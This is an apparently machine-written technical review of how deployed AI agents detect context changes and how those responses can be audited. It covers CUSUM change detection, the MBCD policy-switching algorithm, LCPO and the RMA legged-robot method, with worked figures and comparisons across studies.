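# Detecting context changes in deployed AI agents and auditing how they respond

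## What a context change is, how an agent can respond, and what an audit asks

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly takes in observations, acts on them and observes the result, with little or no human help. It may drive a car, walk a robot across a room or book a flight through a website. Its developers train and test it under particular conditions, but those conditions change once it is in use. For example, a robot's joint fails, the traffic lights go dark or the booking site renames a button. Research on such changes covers how to detect them and how an agent should respond, while auditing covers how someone else can check, usually afterwards, that the response was right.

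An agent's context, or regime, is the set of conditions that, for a time, govern what it observes and what its actions bring about. ("Context" has a different meaning in "context window", the text that a language model can take in at once.) A context change is a shift from one context to another, announced or not, and the change point is the moment it happens. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) gives the example of a person who has to learn a new gait to walk with crutches after an accident. When the leg has healed some weeks later, the person goes back to the old gait without relearning it. The accident and the recovery are both change points, and the recovery brings back a context that the person already knows.

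### Input shift and concept drift

In an input shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the right response Y to any given input X stays the same, so P(Y | X) does not change. In concept drift, the right response to the same input changes, so P(Y | X) changes.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates input shift and concept drift with hospital software that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. If the hospital begins to admit more young adults, the input shift is harmless, because the training data contain plenty of young adults and their risk is low and easy to predict. If it begins to admit patients much older than any in the training data, the input shift may make the predictions badly wrong. If a new strain of microbe appears that is especially dangerous to children, a child now has a different risk from a child with the same record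 last year, which is concept drift. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" more broadly, for any change in the joint distribution of X and Y, including input shifts.

The narrower sense is the useful one for choosing a response. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) showed this on artificial data streams with a change halfway through. On two streams with concept drift, retraining the model raised its accuracy from 0.867 to 0.917 and from 0.604 to 0.862. On a stream where only the inputs shifted, retraining used 2,000 labelled examples and raised accuracy only from 0.894 to 0.896. Detectors that monitor a model's errors also raised alarms on that stream, and nothing in the alarms indicated that retraining was pointless. A detector that monitored only the inputs missed every case of concept drift.

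An input shift can still call for new training data. In the sepsis example, the right answers for older patients have not changed, but the model never learned them. Oda's monitor has a separate verdict, "incomparable", for cases where old and new inputs barely overlap. The data from the two periods then cannot show whether P(Y | X) has changed, and the sensible step is to collect more.

### Why agents are harder to monitor than classifiers

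Actions, unlike mere predictions, affect the environment and through it the agent's later observations, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains. A classifier that labels photographs, for instance, has no influence on which photograph comes next. In an example from *Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025), a recommender system changes the preferences of the users it later learns from. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, similarly describes deployed language models as processes in which each prompt may depend on earlier responses, tool outputs and user feedback. When a monitor detects a change in an agent's inputs, the world may therefore have changed, or the agent may have begun to act differently and so encountered a different part of an unchanged world.

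Dependence between readings also causes statistical problems, because common alarm procedures assume independent readings from a single distribution. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2020) recorded 10,000 runs of a simulated running robot whose policy (its rule for choosing actions) stayed fixed. The robot's rewards, the scores it earned at each step, remained correlated over hundreds of steps, and their variance changed during a run.

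*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, lists the shortage of reliable labels, or correct answers, among the barriers to monitoring. After deployment, labels often arrive late, are expensive or never arrive. Oda found that the monitor detected concept drift about 1,300 samples after the change when labels arrived without delay, 2,300 when they were 1,000 samples late, and 3,300 when they were 2,000 samples late. Late labels did not slow the detection of input shifts, which needs no labels.

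Sometimes the agent's own action prevents anyone from observing the true label. The review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a high-risk prediction that leads doctors to intervene, which prevents the event that would have confirmed it. The patient is likely to stay well whether the warning was correct or false.

Agents built on language models also have more parts that can change. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds that the literature recommends monitoring drift in the agent's memory and retrieved material, changes in the versions and data formats of its tools, and shifts in its environment or workload.

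### Four responses

An agent can respond to a context change by switching between stored modules, which are separate policies, expert networks or models, each suited to some context. Only the selection changes, and the new module can take over at the next step. An agent can also adapt within a single network trained under many conditions. Recent observations alter the network's internal state while its weights stay fixed, and behaviour shifts within moments, often without any explicit alarm. It can fall back on a simpler or safer behaviour held in reserve, which takes control at once, or on a human, who takes control as soon as they are ready. Finally, its developers can retrain it by gathering data from the new context and changing the weights, which takes minutes to months.

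These kinds of response can overlap. For example, Alegre and colleagues note that some adaptive methods take a few small learning steps on recent data, which amounts to a little retraining while the agent runs.

*Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (Ghassemi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for mobile networks that uses all four responses in order, applying them to the small agents that control radio equipment. When live data diverge from the training data for long enough, the system first recalibrates the statistics used to scale its inputs. If that does not help, it fine-tunes a small set of added weights on recent data. After a limited number of failed attempts, it swaps in the best-matching alternative agent, or applies a rule-based safety policy if there is none. In an emulation on a single workstation, finding a match among up to 100 registered agents took 0.09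 milliseconds, and sending the new agent its instructions took 3.4 milliseconds. One round of fine-tuning took 0.35 GPU-hours, or 21 minutes on one graphics processor. The drift that the researchers injected took the system only as far as the swap, so the emulation did not test the safety policy.

How early the fallback should come depends on how much harm a wrong action could do while the slower remedies are under way. Putting it last makes sense for a network that can tolerate twenty minutes of poorer service, but not for a car. Greenberg and Mannor point out that when an autonomous car with a passenger inside starts to behave suspiciously, nobody can start a training process and let it explore; the priority is to notice the problem, then hand over to manual control or stop.

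### Routers and mixtures of experts

A system with several modules needs a router to select which module handles each input. The router can be as simple as a detector with a lookup table, or it can be a learned network. In a mixture of experts, the router and the modules are parts of one network and learn together. The idea goes back to *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991), which proposed a system of many separate networks, each of which learns to handle a subset of the training cases.

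Large language models now use the idea mainly to save computation. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains that a layer has a set of expert sub-networks instead of one large block, and a gating function sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them, usually those with the highest scores. The rest are not used for that token. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 284 billion parameters and activates 13 billion of them, according to *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026).

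A router of this kind chooses experts for each token, and nothing in the design ties an expert to a context in the sense of a regime, so the resemblance to a robot that switches gaits can mislead. In the first few layers of the DeepSeek-V4 models, the choice is not even learned. The developers' report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a fixed function that assigns experts by the token's identity, so the same token goes to the same experts whatever text surrounds it.

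### Detection delay against false alarms

If an agent waits for an alarm before responding, its response will be late when the alarm is late and unnecessary when the alarm is false. Detection delay is the time between the change point and the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is how often the detector signals a change when none has happened. Lowering one raises the other. The classic procedure for managing this trade-off is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), describes in detail.

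CUSUM compares two hypotheses about each new reading x: that it comes from the old distribution f₀, or from the changed one f₁. The log-likelihood ratio L = ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) is positive when the reading fits the changed distribution better and negative when it fits the old one better. The detector keeps a running sum W of these values and resets it to zero whenever it would turn negative:

W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + L(t)), starting from W(0) = 0.

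It raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold h. Without the reset, a long quiet period would build up a large negative total that real evidence of a change would first have to cancel.

If a reading x follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and its mean moves from 0 to 1, the log-likelihood ratio is x − 0.5. If W is at zero and the next three readings are 1.4, 0.1 and 2.0, they add 0.9, −0.4 and 1.5, and W reaches 2.0. Each reading adds −0.5 on average before the change, when the reset keeps W near zero, and 0.5 on average afterwards. The average gain after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. For a mean shift of d standard deviations, it equals d²/2.

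The threshold h depends on how many false alarms an operator will tolerate. The average time to a false alarm is at least e^h steps (*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, 2019), so h = ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 is enough to keep false alarms to an average of at most one per 1,000 steps. The expected delay in detecting a change is roughly h divided by the average gain per step, here 6.9/0.5, or about 14 steps. A shift of three standard deviations gains 4.5 per step, which cuts the delay to about 1.5 steps.

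This delay formula is an approximation that becomes exact only as false alarms become very rare. Among other things, it ignores how far the last reading carries the sum past the threshold. The kernel paper also gives an upper bound with an added term for this overshoot, and the table lists both figures for h = 6.9.

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Average gain per step | Approximate delay (steps) | Upper bound on average delay (steps) |
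|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,380 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 14 | 18 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

A stricter limit on false alarms adds many more steps of delay for small shifts than for large ones. Tightening the limit to one false alarm per million steps doubles h, which also doubles the delay, from 14 steps to 28 for a shift of one standard deviation and from 1,380 to about 2,760 for a shift of a tenth of one. Xie and colleagues show a single simulated run with a shift that small, which is too slight to see in a plot of the readings. A threshold of 2 detected the change 60 steps after it happened at step 500, but a threshold of 1 would have produced a false alarm at step 112.

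These guarantees assume that the readings are independent and that both distributions are known, but neither is usually true of a deployed agent. Greenberg and Mannor therefore estimate from recorded runs how rewards at different steps vary together, weight new rewards accordingly, and set the threshold by resampling those runs. For the running robot, 300 recorded runs gave reasonable results. The method needs a baseline of past behaviour that everyone accepts as normal.

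### What an audit asks

An audit is a check, from records or tests, of how an agent dealt with a context change. It has three questions to answer:

1. Was the change detected, and how long after the change point?
2. Which response was selected, and on what evidence?
3. Did the response work?

A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the next. A detector can promptly flag a harmless input shift, and the system can then retrain unnecessarily. An agent can also perform well after a change that nothing detected, by luck or because its old behaviour happened to suit the new context. The third question is usually the hardest to answer because it requires comparing the result with what another response would have achieved, and the correct labels may be missing for the reasons above.

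Logs are one of three kinds of evidence that bear on these questions. A log is a record of events that the system writes as they happen, such as the time of the alarm, the value of the statistic and the module selected. Ghassemi and colleagues' design logs every rung of the ladder. Complete logs are hard to get for agents in business use. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients. Storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool use would cost too much to be practical, and the data are scattered among companies that do not share them.

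An explanation is an account of why the agent responded as it did, often the reasoning text that a language model produces before it acts. Ghassemi and colleagues consider this text useful for tracing the cause of a fault, but not proof that an action was safe, because it may not reflect the computation that led to the action. To establish safety, they rely on fixed checks of every command and on trials in a simulation.

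In an intervention, the auditor alters one component and observes how the behaviour changes. If an auditor feeds a router the old context's signal under new conditions and the selection stays the same, that signal did not drive the choice, even if the explanation cites it. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* applies this kind of test to DeepSeek-V4-Flash by altering, while the model runs, the learned routing among the parallel channels that carry information from layer to layer. Of the three kinds of evidence, interventions provide the most direct evidence about causes, but they also require the most from the auditor, who needs a working copy of the agent and access to the component. Rao and colleagues list the lack of direct visibility into models among the gaps that hold back monitoring today.

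## A simulated robot that switches between learned policies

Model-Based RL Context Detection (MBCD), a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm that Alegre and colleagues introduced in 2021, combines a CUSUM detector with a library of policies, one for each context. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. MBCD trains a new policy when it encounters an unfamiliar context and switches back to the old policy when a familiar context returns. The experimenters ran all the experiments in simulation, where they set the change points themselves and could check every alarm against them.

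### Origins in RLCD and MOSAIC

Two of MBCD's three authors had worked on an earlier algorithm, RLCD (Reinforcement Learning Context Detection), which appeared in *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006). RLCD stores several models of the environment, each of which predicts the state and reward that will follow an action. It tracks each model's recent prediction error and treats the model with the lowest error as the current context. If every model's error is high, RLCD adds a new model.

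Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, object that RLCD needs a lot of memory and that its rule for adding a model is a heuristic whose output is hard to interpret. RLCD also works only where the states and actions form a finite list, like the squares of a board, whereas a robot's joint angles vary continuously. MBCD replaces RLCD's tables with neural networks and its heuristic with CUSUM.

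Neuroscientists have also paired predictors with controllers. *MOSAIC Model for Sensorimotor Learning and Control* (Haruno, Wolpert and Kawato, 2001) proposes that the brain holds many such pairs, and that each controller contributes to a movement in proportion to how well its predictor anticipates the result. The researchers simulated an arm that had to follow a path while the object in its hand changed every five seconds. Three pairs began with equal shares of control, and after 200 trials each had specialised in one of the three objects.

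Unlike MBCD, MOSAIC blends its controllers and can choose one before moving, based on how the object looks. Blending let a version trained on four objects handle a fifth with intermediate properties about as well as the ones it had learned. When Haruno and colleagues gave a heavy object the shape that had always gone with a light one, the arm started with the wrong controller and switched to the right one soon after the movement began. In MBCD, one policy has full control until the results of its actions provide evidence against the current model.

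### The algorithm step by step

For each context, MBCD stores a dynamics model, a policy and a record of experience. The dynamics model is an ensemble of five neural networks that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. Its prediction is a normal distribution, with a mean and a variance for each quantity. The predicted variance is larger where the five networks disagree, so an unexpected outcome in an unfamiliar situation counts for less.

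At every time step the algorithm does the following:

1. The current policy selects an action, and the robot observes the next state and the reward.
2. For each known context k, the algorithm updates a CUSUM statistic, W(k), with the log-likelihood ratio ln(p(k)/p(current)). Here p(k) is the probability density that context k's model gave to what happened, and p(current) is the density from the model in use.
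3. It updates one more statistic, W(new), for a context that has no model yet. As a stand-in for the missing model, it uses the density of an observation that lies δ standard deviations from its prediction. For the running robot, δ is 2.
4. If no statistic exceeds the threshold h, the context stays the same. Otherwise the context with the largest statistic becomes the current one.
5. After a switch, all the statistics return to zero and the algorithm discards its simulated experience. If "new" had the largest statistic, it creates a dynamics model and an empty record, and copies the previous policy as a starting point.
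6. It adds the latest step to the current context's record. Every 250 steps it retrains the current dynamics model, uses that model to simulate 100,000 single steps, and trains the policy on real and simulated steps together.

MBCD normally chooses a known context that fits the data over "new", which keeps it from learning the same context twice. The known context's model has errors of about one standard deviation, while the stand-in for a new context has a fixed error of two, so the known context's statistic grows faster.

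Because of the order of the steps, the algorithm stores the robot's experience between the change point and the alarm under the old context, and the old dynamics model later trains on it. A delay of a few steps adds little mislabeled data, but a long delay would make the model that the detector uses as its baseline less accurate.

### Why a threshold of 100 still allows a fast alarm

Alegre and colleagues set h to 100 for the running robot. Under the CUSUM bound, false alarms would be about 10⁴³ steps apart on average, so in practice there should be none. A threshold this high could make the detector very slow. For a single reading whose mean shifts by one standard deviation, the expected delay would be about 100/0.5, or 200 steps.

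The robot, however, supplies 18 readings at every step (17 for its state and one for the reward), and their evidence adds up. If e is the error of each prediction in standard deviations, W(new) changes at each step by

½ × (the sum of e² over the 18 readings − 18δ²).

Suppose a joint fails and the old model's predictions are wrong by three standard deviations on every reading. With δ = 2, the statistic gains ½ × 18 × (9 − 4) = 45 per step and passes 100 on the third step. Before the failure, when a typical error is one standard deviation, the formula gives −27 per step, and the reset holds the statistic at zero. In a simulator with little random noise, a well-trained model's standard deviations are small, so a mechanical fault can easily cause errors of many standard deviations.

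The same arithmetic means that the detector misses small changes. If a change leaves the errors at 1.5 standard deviations, W(new) still falls by about 16 per step, so the detector never raises an alarm for a new context, however long the change lasts. The parameter δ therefore sets the smallest change that the system treats as a change.

In the experiments, the statistics crossed the threshold a few steps after each context change. Alegre and colleagues show this in a plot but do not report an average delay.

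### First encounters and returns

The running robot is the Half-Cheetah, a standard test case with seven rigid parts and six joints. It earns more reward the closer it runs to a target speed and the less torque it uses. Alegre and colleagues changed its conditions in three ways. They applied a random headwind, made a joint fail (by disabling it or reversing its torque), or varied the target speed between 1.5 and 2.5.

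They compared MBCD with two learners that each use a single policy for all contexts. Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO) also learns a dynamics model, but only one. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which MBCD uses to train its own policies, learns only from real experience.

Over the first three contexts, MBCD did about as well as MBPO. Both lost reward whenever an unfamiliar context began, MBCD because its new dynamics model was still untrained and MBPO because what it had learned earlier misled it. SAC learned too slowly to perform well in any context before the next one began. At around step 160,000, conditions began to resemble earlier ones. MBCD selected the stored policy and its reward became nearly optimal, while MBPO and SAC had to relearn.

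They had to relearn because of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill when a neural network trains on new data. The same weights produce the behaviour in every context, so an update that improves the gait for a broken joint also alters the gait for a healthy one. MBCD avoids this by leaving the old policy's weights unchanged. When it first meets a new context, it keeps the old skill but still has to learn a new one, so the benefit comes only if the old context returns. Padakandla and colleagues similarly point out that if an environment alternates between contexts A and B, algorithms that restart their estimates at every change relearn each context on every visit.

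The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) recommends that a test of changing conditions show how competent the agent was before the change, how far its performance dropped immediately afterwards, how fast it recovered, and whether it reused what it knew when an earlier regime came back. MBCD's advantage over MBPO on the Half-Cheetah lies almost entirely in this reuse.

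A harder test changed the context every 25 steps, after an initial training period in which MBCD could build its library. Alegre and colleagues added an oracle, an ideal agent that has the best policy for each context from the start and switches without delay. MBCD's total reward stayed close to the oracle's. A three-step delay would put the wrong policy in control 12% of the time, so this suggests that delays were very short or that a few steps of the wrong gait reduced the reward only slightly.

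### Comparison with learners that adapt one model

Meta-learning methods train a model under many conditions so that it can adapt quickly to new ones. The Gradient-Based Adaptive Learner (GrBAL) adapts with a few small weight updates on recent data, and the Recurrence-Based Adaptive Learner (ReBAL) uses the internal state of a recurrent network. Alegre and colleagues trained both methods and MBCD for 60,000 steps, then disabled random joints of the Half-Cheetah every 100 steps. MBCD earned more reward, but the results of GrBAL and ReBAL varied less between runs.

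MBCD also differs from GrBAL and ReBAL in how it chooses actions. GrBAL and ReBAL plan by using the dynamics model to try out many possible action sequences, then take the first action of the best one. MBCD normally uses a trained policy. To separate this effect from that of context detection, the researchers also tested a version of MBCD that plans, and it did worse than the version with policies. Some of MBCD's lead therefore comes from its trained policies.

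The second environment was a two-dimensional maze in which a particle had to reach a goal it could not observe. Either the walls or the goal moved. For this task the researchers raised h to 1,000 and δ to 2.5. Without prior training, MBCD kept its reward high and roughly constant through the changes, while MBPO and SAC could fail even in this simple setting.

In another maze experiment, the agents trained on a set of contexts and then encountered similar ones until step 3,000. After that, the contexts were unlike any in training. MBCD's reward fell briefly while it adapted, but GrBAL and ReBAL performed poorly. This fits the methods' designs, because GrBAL and ReBAL are meta-learners, which rely on new contexts resembling those in training. MBCD can start a new model for an unfamiliar context, though it needs time to learn that model.

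### Auditing the switch

MBCD produces unusually direct evidence for an audit. Alegre and colleagues plot every statistic W(k) over time against the true context changes, so a reader can check when each alarm came. A second plot shows how well every stored model predicted the observations, which is what the algorithm used to select a context. The switching rule is simple enough for an auditor to recompute the selection from a log of these values. The oracle comparison helps to show whether the response worked.

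A log of this kind identifies contexts only by number. In a simulation, the experimenter can look up that context 2 was the failed joint, but an engineer working with a real robot would have to find that out from other records. Because the modules are separate, an auditor could also easily put the same robot in the same conditions, force a different policy to take over and compare the rewards.

The wind context would be a good candidate for that test. MBCD never gave wind its own model and treated it as the default context. Alegre and colleagues explain that the wind did not significantly change how the robot's state evolved, and report that one policy handled both contexts without significant long-term loss of reward. They present the merger as a correct inference that one policy was enough.

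The merger counts as a missed detection under the experimenters' labels, but it was probably the right response in terms of reward, since a separate wind policy would have taken time to train and could have gained little. However, the detector compares predictions and does not estimate how much reward a second policy would get. It would therefore also merge the contexts if the robot were running near the edge of a cliff, where a small change in predictions might matter greatly. The experiment shows that the merger did little harm in this case, but showing that it was optimal would require training a policy on wind alone and comparing the results.

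Because of the merger, MBCD files the windy experience under the default context and retrains the default model on it. The model's predictions then have to cover both conditions, which makes a moderate wind even less likely to raise an alarm in future. An auditor also cannot use the context log to find out whether the robot has ever run in wind.

### Limits of the library

MBCD needs a warm-up period in each new context. The algorithm does not compute its change statistics until the five networks largely agree, so it can miss a second change that happens before then. Alegre and colleagues argue that some warm-up is unavoidable, because an adversary who could change the context arbitrarily fast would defeat any method.

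Assuming a normal distribution is another restriction. If a foot on a wet floor either grips or slips, there are two likely outcomes, and a single bell curve has its centre between them. The optimality result the researchers cite for their many-variable version of CUSUM covers shifts in the mean of a normal distribution. MBCD also has to estimate its distributions from data, so the figure of one false alarm in 10⁴³ steps applies to the idealised procedure and can't be relied on for a learned model.

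Each new context also adds five networks, a policy and a record of experience, and MBCD has no rule for deleting or merging entries. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (Ren, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem. Its method starts with an upper limit on the number of contexts and learns how likely each context is to follow each of the others. From these probabilities it calculates the long-run share of time the system would spend in each context, and it removes any context whose share falls below a threshold. It can also merge similar contexts, though the training objective defines similarity only implicitly. In the paper's experiments, the method recovered the true number of contexts from data. The wind example shows why an auditor would still want a record of each merger.

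### Constraining one network so that it does not forget

Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2024), in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments*, found that MBCD behaved much worse when conditions drifted smoothly. On one artificial sequence, a slight increase in the detector's sensitivity produced 34 change points, none of which marked a meaningful boundary. In some experiments, MBCD created three to seven policies depending only on the random seed, the number that sets a run's random events. In other environments it kept creating policies indefinitely, and the researchers capped the library at seven models.

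Their alternative, Locally Constrained Policy Optimization (LCPO), trains a single policy but limits how much each update can alter its behaviour in other contexts. It solves

minimise L(θ; recent experience), subject to D(θ₀, θ; dissimilar past experience) ≤ c.

L is the ordinary training loss, and θ₀ and θ are the policy's weights before and after the update. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new action probabilities, measured on stored situations whose context differs from the present one. The policy can change in the present context, within the usual limit on the size of an update, but must stay nearly the same in other contexts. LCPO does not force the policy to repeat the actions it took in those past situations, because the policy may have taken them before it had learned to act well.

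In a three-by-three grid, the agent's shortest path to the exit runs through the centre square, which sometimes contains a trap. A2C, a standard learning method with no protection against forgetting, learned the short path but forgot it after the trap became active at training epoch 4,000. When the trap disappeared at epoch 16,000, A2C needed about 2,000 epochs to recover. LCPO recovered almost immediately, even though it had not trained on the safe grid for 12,000 epochs.

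LCPO only has to judge whether two contexts differ, for example by checking whether a past wind reading is more than a set distance from the recent average. It does not have to find change points. In simulated control tasks with 8 to 20 million samples, LCPO maintained its performance with as few as 500 stored samples of past experience.

Hamadanian and colleagues tested LCPO and competing methods on five simulated control tasks, each under four wind sequences. LCPO's average return was higher than MBCD's in all 20 combinations. On the first wind sequence for Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot, LCPO scored 245, SAC 172 and MBCD 153. The best oracle, which had trained beforehand with unlimited access to every context, scored 240.

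Comparing MBCD with SAC tests more directly whether switching policies works better than continuing to train one, because MBCD trains its policies with SAC. MBCD had the higher average in nine of the 20 combinations and SAC in the other 11, and several of the differences were small relative to the uncertainty in the results. Under these winds, keeping a library of policies had no consistent benefit over continuing to train one.

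The researchers also used workloads recorded on a real computer cluster. The agent chose timeouts to stop slow requests from holding up a web service, and the score was tail latency, the delay of the slowest requests.

| Method | Tail latency, workload 1 | Tail latency, workload 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LCPO (three settings) | 1,048–1,076 | 586–617 |
| MBCD | 1,701 | 678 |
| A2C | 1,716 | 604 |
| SAC | 1,854 | 644 |
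| MBPO | 2,531 | 891 |
| Best oracle | 984 | 509 |

Lower values are better. LCPO had a large lead on the first workload, but on the second, plain A2C's result fell within the range of LCPO's three settings. On Reacher, a simulated arm, two other single-policy methods beat LCPO under all four wind sequences. One of them, online elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier data. It did much worse than LCPO on most other tasks, and its best settings depended on how often the context changed.

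The seemingly contradictory results for MBCD come from tests under different conditions. Alegre and colleagues used distinct contexts that the agent could not observe, with stable periods between abrupt changes. Hamadanian and colleagues used wind that often drifted, and they gave the agent recent wind readings. MBCD depends on stable periods, while LCPO depends on observing the context. If a joint failed and no sensor reported it, LCPO would have no way to tell the old situations from the new one. Neither experiment tested a gradual hidden change, such as motor wear, which would be difficult for both methods.

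### Work since 2025

Newer research suggests that a change of body or environment may not require a whole new policy. In *BAPR*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) studied a simulated Half-Cheetah in which the commands to some joints are reversed, in four patterns that each last 250 steps. An earlier version of their system used a router to switch between several policies, and it performed well on one test. But when they audited the mechanism, they found that a single policy with its commands corrected for the reversal was simpler and stronger. They suggest that separately trained policies can develop incompatible gaits, so switching between them mid-stride may do more damage than the fault itself.

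The final system keeps one fixed policy. A separate network estimates from the robot's movement which joints are reversed, and the system flips the sign of the commands to those joints. The network identified the right pattern 98.55% of the time, with a median delay of three steps after a switch. The system's average return was 3,297, against 2,287 for SAC and 2,046 for ESCP, a method that infers the context with a recurrent network. It beat SAC on only seven of ten training runs, and the study did not meet the overall standard for success that the researchers had registered in advance.

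The system also needs both a list of possible reversals and labelled examples for its estimator, while MBCD requires neither. Auditors can also use Zhang and colleagues' caution that a router's accuracy alone does not measure the harm from its errors. Misidentifying a joint that is barely moving has almost no immediate effect, but the same mistake on a joint under heavy load can be harmful.

Other studies examine what a single-policy learner forgets. Hamadanian and colleagues found that MBPO performed poorly even with the true dynamics model in place of its learned one, so better predictions would not have fixed the problem. They attributed this to how MBPO sampled training data, which gave too much weight to early contexts. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) examined agents of the DreamerV3 family, which learn a model of the world and train a policy on experience generated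 by that model. After the agents trained on a sequence of tasks, the world model still predicted the old tasks' rewards about as well as before, but the policy no longer performed those tasks.

The researchers then froze the world model and tried to restore a lost skill without interacting with the environment again. Ordinary reinforcement learning on imagined experience failed in all three runs, but training the policy to imitate the best imagined attempts worked in all three. When they added this imitation training to normal training, the agent retained a chain of four tasks in every run, which replaying old data alone never achieved. Three runs is a small sample, but the experiment is stronger evidence that the fault lies in the policy than a falling reward curve would be.

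In *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) use an agent that plans each action with one shallow world model instead of storing a policy. They designed the model so that learning a new task does not erase the old ones. LCPO's idea of limiting changes to old behaviour has also reappeared in work on much larger systems. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports catastrophic forgetting in models that process images and text when developers train them further with reinforcement learning. Developers usually limit how far behaviour drifts on the current task, but this does not protect earlier tasks, so the paper proposes limiting drift on those tasks instead.

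Forgetting can also affect safety limits. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) removed and restored the Half-Cheetah's legs every million steps while requiring it to stay below about 3.2 metres per second. Across this and two other robot tasks, existing methods generally failed to stay within the safety limits while retaining earlier skills. Penalising changes to important weights only partly helped. The agent was told when each task changed, but a deployed robot would face the same conflict and also have to detect the damage.

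## Walking robots that infer their conditions as they move

Some walking robots adapt with a single policy, without raising an alarm and switching policies as MBCD does. The policy uses a continually updated estimate of the robot's conditions, so when the ground becomes slippery, the estimate changes and the robot adjusts its gait.

The main reason for this design is speed. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) point out in *RMA* that a legged robot has only fractions of a second to adapt. Even collecting three to five minutes of walking data on rocky ground may be infeasible, because a robot with an unsuitable policy would keep falling and damage itself. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), therefore does all its learning in simulation.

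### The two training phases of RMA

RMA has a base policy that controls the legs and an adaptation module that estimates the conditions. It uses no camera. Kumar and colleagues built it for the A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot with three motors in each leg.

In phase 1, the base policy learns to walk on uneven simulated ground by reinforcement learning. The simulator supplies 17 values that a real robot cannot easily measure: the friction, the terrain height, the strength of each of the 12 motors, and three numbers for the load's mass and position. An encoder network compresses these values into eight numbers, called z. At each step, the base policy receives z, its own previous action and the robot's state (joint angles and speeds, tilt and foot contacts), and it outputs a target angle for each joint. The encoder and the policy train together on the same reward, so z comes to contain the information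 about the conditions that helps the robot walk. This phase took about 24 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics processor.

The 17 facts are not available outside the simulator, so in phase 2 the adaptation module learns to estimate the code without them. Its input is the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. These help because the load, the ground and the motors affect how a joint's actual movement differs from the commanded one. Training minimises ‖ẑ − z‖², the squared difference between the module's estimate ẑ and the true code z. During training, the simulated robot walks using the module's estimates, which are poor at first, so the training data include stumbles as well as good walking. Phase 2 took three hours.

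On the real robot, the base policy runs 100 times a second and the adaptation module 10 times a second. The policy uses the module's latest code, and no weights change. RMA has no alarm threshold, but it still responds with a delay. A tenth of a second after the robot steps onto oil, only 10 of the 50 steps in the module's input were recorded on oil. Kumar and colleagues say adaptation takes less than a second.

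### Trials on real and simulated ground

Outdoors, the A1 walked over sand, mud and tall grass without failing. It got down the stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of trials and crossed piles of cement and pebbles in 80%, although its training included no stairs, sinking ground or vegetation. Indoors, it stepped down 15 cm in 80% of trials and crossed a memory-foam mattress in all of them. With its feet wrapped in plastic, it crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. It also carried loads of up to 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate, even though it had trained with loads of only up to 6 kg. With the adaptation module switched off, the robot rarely fell under loads above 8 kg, but it did not move forward.

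Each indoor percentage comes from five trials, so 80% means four successes. The simulated tests used 1,000 episodes for each of three trained policies. Conditions changed at random about every 100 steps and came from slightly wider ranges than in training.

| Method | Success rate in simulation |
|---|---|
| Base policy with the true code | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Single policy trained without any code | 62.4% |
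| Policy with estimates of the 17 factors | 56.5% |
| RMA with adaptation switched off | 52.1% |
| Code optimised by trial and error in the new conditions | 41.7% |

Estimating the code instead of knowing it lowered performance by less than three percentage points. Switching adaptation off lowered it by 21 points, but this overstates the benefit of adapting, because the base policy had learned to rely on the code. The policy trained without a code is a fairer comparison, and RMA outperformed it by 11 points.

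Estimating the 17 factors directly worked worse than estimating the code. Different combinations of factors can produce the same movement, so the robot can't always tell them apart, and it doesn't need to if they require the same gait. Trial and error performed worst because it needed 40,000 steps of experience, and by then the conditions had changed many times.

### Blending the actions of several experts

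RMA's base policy produces every gait with one small network. *MoE-Loco* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a mixture of six experts. The policy controls the Go2, another four-legged robot, in nine tasks, including crossing bars, crawling under low barriers and walking on its hind legs. Like RMA, it works without a camera and learns to estimate hidden conditions from movement.

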